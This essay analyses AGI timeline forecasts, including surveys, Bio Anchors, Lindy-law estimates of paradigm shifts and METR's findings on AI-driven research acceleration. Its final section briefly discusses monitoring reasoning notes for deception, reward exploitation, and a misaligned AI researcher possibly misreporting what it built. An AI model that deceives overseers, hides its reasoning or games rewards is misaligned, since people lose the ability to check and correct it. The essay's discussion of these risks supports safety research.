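Experiments on existing systems can't show what AGI will contain, but some people have directly estimated how likely it is to come from deep learning. Others have forecast only when AGI will arrive, and many of their calculations hold only if existing methods are enough.

### Direct forecasts

Barnett (2020) asked users of the forecasting website Metaculus, *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* In November 2025, the combined forecast of 274 participants was 95 percent. About a year earlier, with 267 participants, the median was also 95 percent, but the mean was only 84.8. If every forecast counted equally, the upper half averaged between 95 and 100 percent, so the lower half must have averaged between about 70 and 75. Either many forecasters had some doubts or a few had very strong ones.

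The 95 percent forecast deserves only moderate weight. The question stays open until the end of 2099 unless AGI arrives first, so forecasters may wait a long time to learn whether they were right. Only seven more people joined in the year between the two figures, which suggests most of the forecasts are old. The answer also depends on which sense of "based on" a judge would apply to a system half neural network and half symbolic planner.

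AI researchers sound much more doubtful. AAAI (2025), a professional society for AI researchers, surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field, and 76 percent of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. News reports narrowed this to language models, as in The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* and Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*. The question covered all current approaches but asked only about scaling them up, so a respondent who thought AGI would be a deep network with a new way of storing memories should have answered "unlikely".

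Of the respondents, 67 percent were mainly affiliated with academia and 19 percent with corporate research, although companies build the strongest models. About a fifth of respondents were students. The survey came out in March 2025, before AI systems settled famous mathematical problems and learned the ARC-AGI-3 games, so some respondents may have changed their minds.

AAAI also asked what share of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. Of those who answered, 61.8 percent said at least half, and the rest said a quarter or less. Jones reports in *This AI combo could unlock human-level intelligence* that the vast majority of members didn't think neural networks alone would be enough. But only slightly more than half of the respondents answered the questions on reasoning, and people who work on symbolic methods may have been keener to answer them. It is also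 unclear how to measure half of a system's techniques, since by lines of code Claude Code is already almost entirely conventional software.

In November 2020, users of the online forum LessWrong gave probabilities that AGI would come from deep learning "with small variations" (such as a later GPT with reinforcement learning and more scale), that it would take one to three more insights as important as deep learning, or that it would take more than three. One participant was surprised that so many people expected to need insights that large. Another wondered what would count as such an insight, and suggested that a successor to backpropagation would but that a good way of learning from several senses at once would not.

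A single person could give answers that match all three results. Suppose a forecaster divides the possibilities like this:

| How the first AGI is built | Probability |
|---|---|
| By scaling up current approaches | 20% |
| With deep learning and other small variations | 20% |
| With deep learning and further insights of similar importance | 50% |
| Without deep learning as its basis | 10% |

She would tell AAAI that scaling is unlikely to be enough, because she gives it a 20 percent chance. She would give a 40 percent chance that small variations are enough (the sum of the first two rows) and would answer Barnett's question with 90 percent (the sum of the first three).

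So the results don't contradict one another, but the three groups may still disagree. An AAAI member who expects half of a reasoning system to be symbolic might well answer Barnett's question with a probability much lower than 95 percent. To find out, someone would have to ask the same people all three questions.

### A bet on the transformer

Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, two machine-learning researchers, made a bet about a narrower category. Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like" model still has the best results on most language benchmarks on January 1, 2027. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money market on the bet, gave this a 64 percent chance in April 2026. Six months earlier, Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) had given nearly the same event a 98 percent chance, though only 19 people had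 made forecasts. The 34-point gap is a good reason not to rely heavily on either number.

One trader on Manifold stopped betting against the transformer after concluding that researchers would mostly give up looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning. If that is right, the transformer could keep its lead because few people are trying to replace it.

The bet's outcome could also depend on how people interpret the word "like". Another Manifold question, *Will the first AGI be a transformer?*, is stricter and requires the model to pass information between tokens mainly through attention. A transformer with a mixture of experts qualifies under this rule, but Mamba doesn't. The Nvidia hybrid that beat a transformer has only a few attention layers, so it probably wouldn't qualify either, although many people might call it transformer-like.

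The bet ends in less than four weeks. It may be hard to settle, because OpenAI has disclosed little about how its best models work. Even if Frankle loses, the new leading model will probably be another deep network.

### How Bio Anchors turns computation into a date

Most AGI forecasts give a date without estimating deep learning's role. The most influential of the early 2020s was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy, usually called Bio Anchors. Alexander (2022) explains its method in *Biological Anchors*. Cotra forecast "transformative AI", which would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did and would probably have to be about as intelligent as people. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, and then when somebody would be able to afford it.

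Cotra started with the brain, which has about 10^15 synapses, the junctions between neurons. If each synapse carries about one signal a second and each signal counts as one arithmetic operation, the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. She assumed that engineers would need ten times as many, or 10^16, to do the same work.

That is the cost of running the system, and training costs far more. At about ten operations per parameter, 10^16 operations a second implies a network with 10^15 parameters, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-3 had. Cotra used trends from earlier machine-learning projects to estimate how much computation it would take to train a network of that size. The result depends on the "horizon", which is how long the system must wait to learn how well an action worked. For a slot machine this is about a second, and for starting a company it might be ten years. Cotra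 didn't know which horizon AGI would need, so she used three. She also added three estimates that rely on biology in other ways:

| Anchor | Operations needed with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, horizon of minutes | 10^30 | 20% |
| Neural network, horizon of hours | 10^33 | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of years | 10^36 | 15% |
| One human childhood | 10^24 | 5% |
| All of evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
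| Human genome | 10^33 | 10% |

The childhood figure is the brain's 10^15 operations a second multiplied by the roughly 10^9 seconds it takes to grow up. Cotra calculated the evolution figure by multiplying 10^16 seconds of animal life by 10^20 animals alive at a time and 10^5 operations a second per animal, which treats nearly all animals as tiny worms. The last anchor uses the amount of information in the genome as the number of parameters. The weights add up to 90 percent, leaving 10 percent outside all six anchors.

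In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 operations, so 10^33 of them would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, far more money than there is in the world. Cotra expected three trends to close the gap. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of about 1 percent of national income. In this model, transformative AI arrives when a large enough training run becomes affordable. After combining the anchors, with wide uncertainty around each, Cotra gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

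Cotra makes an assumption about deep learning when she uses the brain's computation to estimate how much computation training would take. The three neural-network anchors, which have 65 percent of the weight, are valid only if a large enough network, trained for long enough with roughly the methods of 2020, becomes as capable as a person. Nothing in neuroscience guarantees this. The childhood anchor requires an algorithm that learns about as efficiently as a child does, which nobody had. The evolution anchor depends least on deep learning, because any search method that worked as well as natural selection would suffice.

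Alexander illustrates the danger with an imaginary Victorian scientist who wants to predict space travel. The Moon travels through space, so he works out when ships will be as big as the Moon. Starting from the 200-metre *Great Eastern* in 1858 and doubling the length every 18 years, he gets 2052. He has extrapolated something easy to measure, but he would need to know about rockets to predict space travel.

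In reply to this kind of objection, Cotra argued that researchers with unlimited computation could in principle already build AGI, by rerunning evolution or using AIXI. New ideas reduce the computation needed, and the model includes them as algorithmic progress. This is a good answer as long as new ideas arrive steadily enough for a single rate to describe them.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2021 essay against forecasting AGI from the brain's processing power. His first example was Hans Moravec, a roboticist who predicted in 1988 that computers would match that power in 2010 and that human-level AI would follow from this. Computers reached his estimate two years early, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky compared such forecasts to predicting when AGI will arrive from the 20 watts a brain uses. Computers use energy very differently from brains, and he saw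 no reason to think they would use computation in the same way.

His more important objection was that the people who build AGI will probably use a new method, rather than a version of the methods in Cotra's model that needs less computation. If AGI arrives in 2040, he expected it to come from a method that nobody knew in 2021, with its own relationship between computation and ability.

He tested this against the past. At Cotra's rate, algorithms became about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, so the methods of 2006 with 50 times as much computation should have been able to produce the best AI of 2021. That seemed absurd to him. The model also implied that a pre-transformer design could have matched GPT-2 with only about twice the computation. Gundlach and colleagues later estimated a 77-fold gap between LSTMs and transformers in 2017, which supports him on this point.

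*Biological Anchors* reproduces the discussion that followed, in which Paul Christiano, who had helped Cotra with the report, compared the effects of hardware and algorithms on computer chess. He first considered what it would have taken to win the 1995 computer chess championship. Modern algorithms would have cut the computation needed about 50-fold, while modern hardware would have cut the cost far more than 1,000-fold, so hardware mattered much more. But he added that algorithms mattered more for reaching the standard of 2015, because old algorithms basically can't reach it however much hardware they have.

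Mark Xu explained this by suggesting that each algorithm has a range within which extra computation helps, and that new algorithms mainly extend that range. Carl Shulman argued that researchers tend to find the next algorithm once they have enough computation to experiment with it. If both are right, Cotra didn't need to know the next method to use computation as a fairly good guide to progress, because researchers would keep finding new methods in time to use the extra computation.

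The weak point is the assumption that researchers will find better algorithms "in time". AGI is a standard that nobody has reached, so it resembles the second chess comparison more than the first. Researchers found better chess algorithms before the old ones had held them back for long, but that doesn't guarantee they will do the same for continual learning or whatever else AGI turns out to need.

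Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, replied that Yudkowsky was too confident that a new paradigm would arrive. Deep learning had produced most of AI's breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and neural networks had been among the leading approaches for most of the field's history. AI may have changed paradigms more often before 2012, but if so, that was probably because it was making less progress. Karnofsky thought dramatically new approaches were possible, but saw no good reason to be confident that one would dominate by 2040.

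Yudkowsky's objection mostly makes the date of AGI more uncertain in both directions. A new method might greatly reduce the computation AGI needs, or deep learning might fail and an alternative might take decades to find. Yudkowsky expected AGI sooner than Cotra did, because he thought new methods would make training more like a childhood and less like evolution. But past forecasters who relied on computation, including Moravec, predicted AI too early.

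### Why the date was too late

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) looks back at the forecast after almost six years and gives it a lot of credit. AI did improve mainly because companies built enormous data centres, and Cotra's predictions of spending and chip prices were close. But by February 2026 most forecasts of AGI ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and its date of 2052 looked about twenty years too late.

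The explanation comes from a 2025 analysis by John Crox, who compared the model's inputs with data from Epoch AI. The key figure is the growth of effective computation, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Cotra had expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, as had Tom Davidson, who published an extended version of the model in 2023. It actually grew 10.7-fold a year, because computation alone grew 3.6-fold and algorithms became 3.0 times as efficient. The two forecasters had expected algorithms to improve only 1.3-fold a year, which implies that they expected computation to grow about 2.8-fold.

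A simplified calculation shows how much each mistake mattered. GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations to train in 2020. If AGI needs 10^33, effective computation must grow by a factor of 10^10, which takes 10/log₁₀(3.6), or about 18 years, at the expected rate. Replacing the inputs one at a time gives:

| Inputs | Growth per year | Date for 10^33 |
|---|---|---|
| Both as expected | 3.6× | 2038 |
| Actual computation, expected algorithms | 4.7× | 2035 |
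| Expected computation, actual algorithms | 8.3× | 2031 |
| Both actual | 10.7× | 2030 |

Cotra's median was later than 2038 because her model assumes that growth slows over time and some of her anchors require far more than 10^33 operations. But the table supports the finding in Alexander's review that correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress would have brought her forecast very close to current ones. Davidson's model gave 2030 when Crox put Epoch's numbers into it.

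Cotra took her rate for algorithms mainly from one paper, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that matching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012. The computation needed had halved about every 16 months, a gain of roughly 1.7-fold a year. Cotra then lowered this rate, because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on an AGI that doesn't exist yet. The adjustment was reasonable but went in the wrong direction. Alexander explains that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, and that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks at the frontier. Cotra had warned readers that she spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

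The corrected figure is still uncertain because it may include gains from better data, a problem Anson Ho sees in most such estimates. If better data produced much of the threefold annual gain, a forecast of 2030 relies on data continuing to improve at the same pace.

Cotra's model was also overconfident. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that it used single values instead of ranges for important inputs such as algorithmic progress. Partly for this reason, it gave less than a 10 percent chance to AGI arriving as early as the median forecast of February 2026. An informal test could easily fail to reveal this. In 2022 Alexander changed several inputs at once, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, but his changes partly cancelled out because he assumed faster algorithmic progress, slower improvement in chips and lower spending.

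None of these corrections tests the assumption that known methods can turn computation into AGI. The 2030 forecast relies on it as much as the 2052 forecast did.

Alexander thinks the evidence so far favours Cotra on this point, because he saw no paradigm shift in AI of the kind Yudkowsky described. He considers the nearest candidate, the arrival in 2024 of models that reason at length before answering, too small to count. If current forecasts are correct, Yudkowsky was still right to expect AGI well before 2050. He had reasoned that either deep learning would succeed quickly or people would find something better, and so far the first seems to be happening. That argument is convincing only if researchers can find a replacement fairly quickly when they need one.

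### Where forecasters disagree

Many newer forecasts extrapolate trends in what AI can do, which avoids guessing how much computation AGI needs. Sarma and colleagues describe the best-known of these trends, which comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR measures how long a human professional needs for the tasks that a model completes half the time. This task length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

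The trend includes the arrival of reasoning models, so extending it assumes that researchers will keep finding improvements as good as the earlier ones, not that the methods of 2025 will be enough by themselves. The earlier improvements were all forms of deep learning or tools added to it, and we can't tell from the trend when such improvements will run out.

Sarma and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, call whether scaling is enough "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting". They split this into two questions, whether scaling will continue to improve models and whether those improvements will produce general intelligence. Someone can answer yes to the first and no to the second. They also found that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and see the same data often reach very different conclusions, so more information may not settle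 the matter quickly.

They describe two main camps on the technical question. "Scaling maximalists" expect current architectures and AI-assisted research to produce AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. "Paradigm shift advocates" think the field needs more than that. The more optimistic expect AGI in the 2030s or 2040s, and the more sceptical in the 2050s or later. A third group, "economic skeptics", mainly doubts that AGI would change the economy quickly, and can accept almost any date for its arrival.

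The name of the second camp is misleading. According to Sarma and colleagues, its members share the belief that AGI will come through deep learning but needs important work beyond scaling. Both technical camps therefore expect deep learning to be part of AGI. They disagree about whether the current recipe is enough, and their dates differ mostly by how long the missing work is expected to take. Some people in the second camp, such as Gary Marcus, doubt deep learning itself much more than this description suggests.

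To settle the disagreement, Sarma and colleagues would look at models whose training costs at least $10 billion. If these models can handle unfamiliar reasoning, cause and effect, and problems with many steps, the case for scaling becomes much stronger. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games and the recent mathematics are some evidence of this kind. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical questions, by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30 percent. An OpenAI model has since solved one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, about 14 years before 2040.

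Results like these also bear on the most pessimistic view Sarma and colleagues describe, which is that current systems can't reach AGI or invent the architecture that would. If that is true, people will have to find the missing ideas themselves, and faster chips and larger training runs will do little to speed up the search. A system that can settle a famous open problem might help, but proving a theorem someone has already stated is different from inventing a new kind of learning.

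## How long would AGI be delayed if a new paradigm were needed?

If LLMs never become AGI, AGI will be far off only if the missing idea is far off too, though people who doubt that LLMs will get there often conclude that the wait must be long. Scott Alexander made this point about the missing idea in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) and estimated the wait from the ages of the field's existing ideas.

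### Alexander's calculation

Alexander pictures AI methods as a family tree in which all of today's chatbots share a recent ancestor and AGI may branch off earlier. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks and will probably use deep learning. Critics such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus usually say the field went wrong with the transformer or the LLM. So Alexander asks how long it will take to find something as important as the transformer or, in a more pessimistic case, deep learning itself.

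His answer relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on lasting. Suppose an idea has led its field for a years, and we are looking at it at a random moment in its reign. The fraction of the reign that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The idea will lead for more than t further years only if that fraction is below a/(a + t), so:

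P(more than t further years) = a/(a + t)

The median wait is the t that makes this one half, which is t = a. The 25th percentile is the wait that has a one-in-four chance of being enough. It requires a/(a + t) = 3/4, which gives t = a/3. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, and Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010. The last column, which he doesn't give, comes from setting the formula to one quarter:

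| Idea to match | Age in 2026 | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning | 16 years | about 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

Alexander emphasises the short waits. Three to five years is about as long as many believers in LLMs expect AGI to take, so even someone who is sure that LLMs will fail should take the next few years seriously. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the need for a new paradigm as proof of a long delay. But the same formula gives a one-in-four chance that nothing as important as the transformer will appear before 2053.

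He regards these waits as upper limits because the formula uses only an idea's age and ignores the number of researchers, which has grown very fast in AI. He answers the objection that the easiest ideas have already been found by arguing that fields usually gain researchers as their problems get harder, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant.

### Which ideas count

The estimated delay depends heavily on which past advance the new idea has to match in importance. Alexander's list of landmarks runs from the neural networks of the 1950s to the reasoning models of 2024. If AGI needs only another advance as big as reasoning models, the median wait is two years and the 25th percentile is eight months. If it needs something as fundamental as the perceptron of 1958, the median is 68 years. We can't determine from the formula which comparison is right, because that depends on what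 today's systems lack.

Even recent events are hard to classify. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a sudden jump in performance, followed by improvement two to three times as fast as before. But an index based on a coding test that allows only five attempts showed no acceleration. Developers also changed several things within a few months, including the amount of reinforcement learning and the computation a model uses to answer, so it is unclear how much any single idea contributed.

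Alexander's formula estimates the wait for the next advance as big as the transformer, but that advance may not be the one AGI needs. For example, a design that made LLMs a hundred times cheaper to train would transform the industry, yet the models might be no better at continual learning.

AGI may need several ideas, too. LeCun and Steven Byrnes point to different gaps, for example, and both could be right. Suppose AGI needs two separate ideas, each as hard to find as the transformer, and the two searches don't affect each other. The chance of finding one within t years is t/(9 + t), so the chance of finding both is:

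(t/(9 + t))²

The chance within three years is (3/12)² = 1/16, or about 6 percent, compared with 25 percent for one idea. It reaches 25 percent only after nine years and 50 percent after about 22. These estimates may be too pessimistic, because one idea can solve several problems. For example, a network that learned continually from a robot's experience might acquire both a lasting memory and a better understanding of physical objects.

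### From an idea to a working system

The transformer appeared in 2017 and ChatGPT in 2022. Alexander attributes most of those five years to scaling up, which companies have now done. If someone found a new method in 2030, any leading company willing to invest in it could quickly provide enough computation to train a network the size of a human brain with it.

This is convincing for a method that runs well on existing chips and fits into existing training. Reasoning models spread quickly because developers could build them from LLMs they already had. A method that replaced pretraining would take longer, because engineers would have to repeat some of the work that made very large training runs stable. People would also have to notice the method, and language researchers took about 16 months to notice the transformer.

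Alexander expects companies to look much harder for a new paradigm once they need one. He thinks they won't risk much on alternatives while scaling still works. If it stopped working, he expects a few months of confusion while they tried ideas they already had, and then progress would resume at about the old rate. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten thought companies were already trying every available approach, and gave Ilya Sutskever's as an example, but agreed that most researchers would join the search only after scaling had stalled.

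"A few months" is the least well supported number in Alexander's essay. It depends on at least one existing idea being good enough. If none is, a crisis at the leading companies would bring more people and money to the search for a new one, but nobody could know how much longer that would take.

### Combining the two routes

A forecast should include both the chance that the current recipe is enough and the chance that people find something else in time. Suppose a forecaster wants the probability of AGI within five years. She thinks the current recipe has a 0.5 chance of being enough, and that if it is, AGI has a 0.6 chance of arriving in that time. If it isn't, she assumes that AGI needs one idea as important as the transformer and then a year of scaling up. That leaves four years for the discovery, which has a chance of 4/(9 + 4) = 4/13, or about 0.31. Her total is:

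0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 4/13 = 0.30 + 0.15 ≈ 0.45

If she ignored the second route, she would get 0.30. This mistake is easy to make, because it feels natural to treat "LLMs won't get there" as meaning "AGI won't arrive soon". The next table changes only her confidence in the current recipe:

| Chance that the current recipe is enough | AGI within five years, first route only | Both routes |
|---|---|---|
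| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.31 |

If someone's confidence in the recipe drops from 0.8 to 0.2, their forecast falls by three quarters when they ignore the second route, but by only about a third when they include both. Whether LLMs are a dead end therefore matters less for the date of AGI than people who argue about it tend to assume.

By the same calculation, if the current recipe fails, the forecaster's median wait for AGI is ten years, nine to discover a new paradigm and one to scale it up. The delay is shorter than the wait because researchers are already looking for new ideas while companies scale up the old ones. If the recipe would otherwise have produced AGI in five years, its failure causes a median delay of five years, with a 31 percent chance of no delay and a 25 percent chance of a delay of more than 23 years.

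The second route's chance is probably lower than 4/13. Thousands of people are trying to fix the recipe's known problems, so if the recipe failed despite their work, that would be evidence that the missing idea is hard to find. If two ideas were needed instead of one, the second route's chance would fall to (4/13)², or about 0.09, and the total to about 0.35.

### Would a new paradigm advance quickly?

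Byrnes thinks one year is about right for the last stage, but he expects that year to produce far more than AGI. He believes that once a brain-like learning algorithm does anything impressive that LLMs can't, it will need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years that the well-known scenario *AI 2027* allows for a similar advance. He expects the step to superintelligence to take zero to two calendar years.

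Byrnes argues that human intelligence has a fairly simple core, because the brain's design has to fit into a small genome and the same design that evolved for life on the savannah later produced science and computers. Researchers who understood that core could therefore build it without thousands of special-purpose additions. He guesses that a single gaming GPU could train such a system to human level, with about a thousandth of the computation that developers used for LLMs in 2022.

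He also thinks most of the work would happen before anyone noticed. An LLM becomes useful early by imitating human text, but a brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, much as AlphaGo Zero did at Go. It would look unimpressive until it could outdo LLMs at something, and he thinks it would be nearly finished by then.

One objection is that a method with a simple core could still take a long time to develop. The essentials of a modern LLM fit in about 30 pages, but researchers needed many years to get from the first versions to today's. Early versions of a new method would probably also be inefficient, perhaps needing a thousand times as much computation as a brain. Companies could run them in large data centres and combine them with LLMs, so people could watch their abilities grow over time.

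A critic of Byrnes estimated that Go systems like AlphaGo Zero gained two to four standard deviations of human skill with each tenfold increase in computation. At that rate, going from a skilled amateur to far beyond the world champion, a gain of 5.5 standard deviations, takes roughly 30 to 300 times as much computation. The same critic expects general AI to gain only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase when it reaches the level of top experts. Gaining 5.5 standard deviations would then take about 4.6 tenfold increases, or roughly 40,000 times as much computation.

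Evolution is evidence against an algorithm that does nothing until every part is in place. Natural selection mostly keeps changes that help immediately, so the brain's method must have worked in simpler forms. But engineers who copy a finished design can still get nothing from a partial copy. If they copied a steam engine one part at a time, it might do nothing until they added the last part, even though its inventors had improved it gradually.

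The objections make a jump within weeks seem unlikely, but they don't rule out a very fast advance over a year or two. Byrnes's estimate of the computation is harder to accept, because it depends on a theory of the brain that nobody has turned into a working system.

Byrnes's claim has little effect on the forecast for when AGI will arrive. If the final stage took no time, the combined forecast above would rise from 0.45 to 0.48, and if it took two years, it would fall to about 0.43. Most of the uncertainty is about the discovery, which Byrnes doesn't claim will be easy. The speed of the final stage matters much more for how much warning people would get.

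### Could AI find the successor?

All these estimates are based on the pace of human research. Sam Altman has bet that the transformer will have a successor, and he expects AI models to help find it. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028 that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment".

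The best outside evidence on how much AI already helps comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They saw internal data, including the scores of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes their main conclusions. Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the reason. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

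Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The main public evidence is a benchmark index on which Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to Infobae, METR warns that the index covers tasks easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers.

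In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model gave a much higher number, saying it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, but even if they are accurate, overall progress may have only doubled. If AI makes half the work on a 12-month project 12 times as fast and doesn't help with the other half, the project takes 0.5 + 6 = 6.5 months, which is only 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic's contributors were also merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, but Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR infers from this only that each researcher's total output had more than doubled.

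METR's estimate led forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, to change their minds within days. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had become only slightly shorter. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Such a system alone would be more useful to a company than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

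They calculated that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. That fits METR's figures, since 80 percent of the extra 0.9 on the benchmark index gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. Their simple extrapolations now put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027.

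The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them rely on data from the same company over the same few months. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and couldn't settle on why their earlier model had been wrong. But a measured speed-up is better evidence than anything they had in August, and it was reasonable to move the dates a long way.

If AI sped up the search for new paradigms by a factor of 1.7, four years of searching would equal 6.8 years at the old pace. In Alexander's formula, that would raise the chance of finding a transformer-sized idea in time from 4/13 (0.31) to 6.8/15.8 (0.43), and the combined forecast from 0.45 to about 0.52. The effect would be far greater if a superhuman researcher arrived in 2027. All of this assumes that AI helps with new ideas as much as it helps with well-specified tasks, and METR didn't measure whether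 it does.

### Working within a framework and replacing it

Many sceptics doubt that AI systems could find a new paradigm, because they think current systems are good at making predictions within an existing framework but poor at replacing it. An astronomer who believed that the Sun went round the Earth could predict the planets' positions better and better by adding circles to their orbits, without considering that the Earth moves. Similarly, an AI system could keep improving the transformer without finding what should replace it.

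Readers on Astral Codex Ten discussed a version of this argument based on "hyperpolation", which means extending a pattern in a direction that the data doesn't cover. Someone who has measured the temperature at many points along a road can estimate it between those points or further along the road, but estimating it high above the road requires hyperpolation. One reader thought that LLMs were systematically bad at this and that scaling wouldn't fix it. Another replied that people find it hard too, so the weakness is weak evidence about whether the current paradigm is enough. A third gave an anecdote, which can't settle the matter, about a chatbot that read notes for a novel and pointed out, unprompted, that under the invented society's theory of souls the heroine wasn't her parents' child.

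The people closest to AI research agree that AI still has limits. METR was told that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, although there were signs that it would soon contribute more on its own. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. Byrnes goes further and expects LLMs to remain useful tools, like search engines and PyTorch.

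The sceptics' argument is weaker than it seems when applied to a successor to the transformer, because finding one may not require a new framework. The transformer's inventors were looking for a network that scored higher at translation, and AI systems can do that kind of search by proposing a design, training a small version, measuring its error and trying again thousands of times. They could also revisit neglected ideas, such as recurrent networks that nobody tried to scale properly. This work needs more labour than insight, though the experiments still need computation.

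The argument is much stronger for the kind of algorithm that Byrnes expects. If that algorithm does nothing impressive until it is nearly complete, a system that follows improvements in a score will get no signal that it is on the right track. Someone has to believe in the idea through years of poor results, as Geoffrey Hinton did with backpropagation and capsule networks. So AI will probably shorten the wait for a better kind of deep network more than the wait for an alternative to deep learning.

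### Safety work tied to LLMs

Much current safety research is specific to LLMs, and a new paradigm could make some of it obsolete. In the forecast of 0.45 above, 0.30 comes from the current recipe, so about two-thirds of the chance of AGI within five years involves systems that today's researchers can study directly. If a forecaster gives the recipe only a 0.2 chance of being enough, that share falls to about a third.

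Some safety research would carry over to a new paradigm better than the rest. Developers can look for signs of deception in a reasoning model's written notes, but only because the model reasons in words. A system that kept its reasoning in its internal activity would leave no notes to check. Research on how systems learn to exploit flaws in their rewards should apply to almost anything trained by reinforcement learning, including the agents that Rich Sutton wants to build. Tests before release would be less reliable for a system that keeps learning, because it could acquire an ability after passing them.

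Regulation could have a similar gap. Rules that apply to the largest data centres make sense while only a few companies can afford to train the best models. If Byrnes is right about how much computation is needed, tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence once the method was public, and few of them would own a large data centre. He therefore thinks researchers should prepare for brain-like AI while it still looks irrelevant, and that they can start by studying the brain.

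LLM safety would still matter if an LLM designed the successor. People would have to rely on that LLM to report honestly what it had built, and few could check the design themselves. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and warn that letting a misaligned one improve AI further would put people in an extremely bad position. On their forecast, developers have about a year to solve this problem for LLMs, whether or not LLMs ever become AGI.
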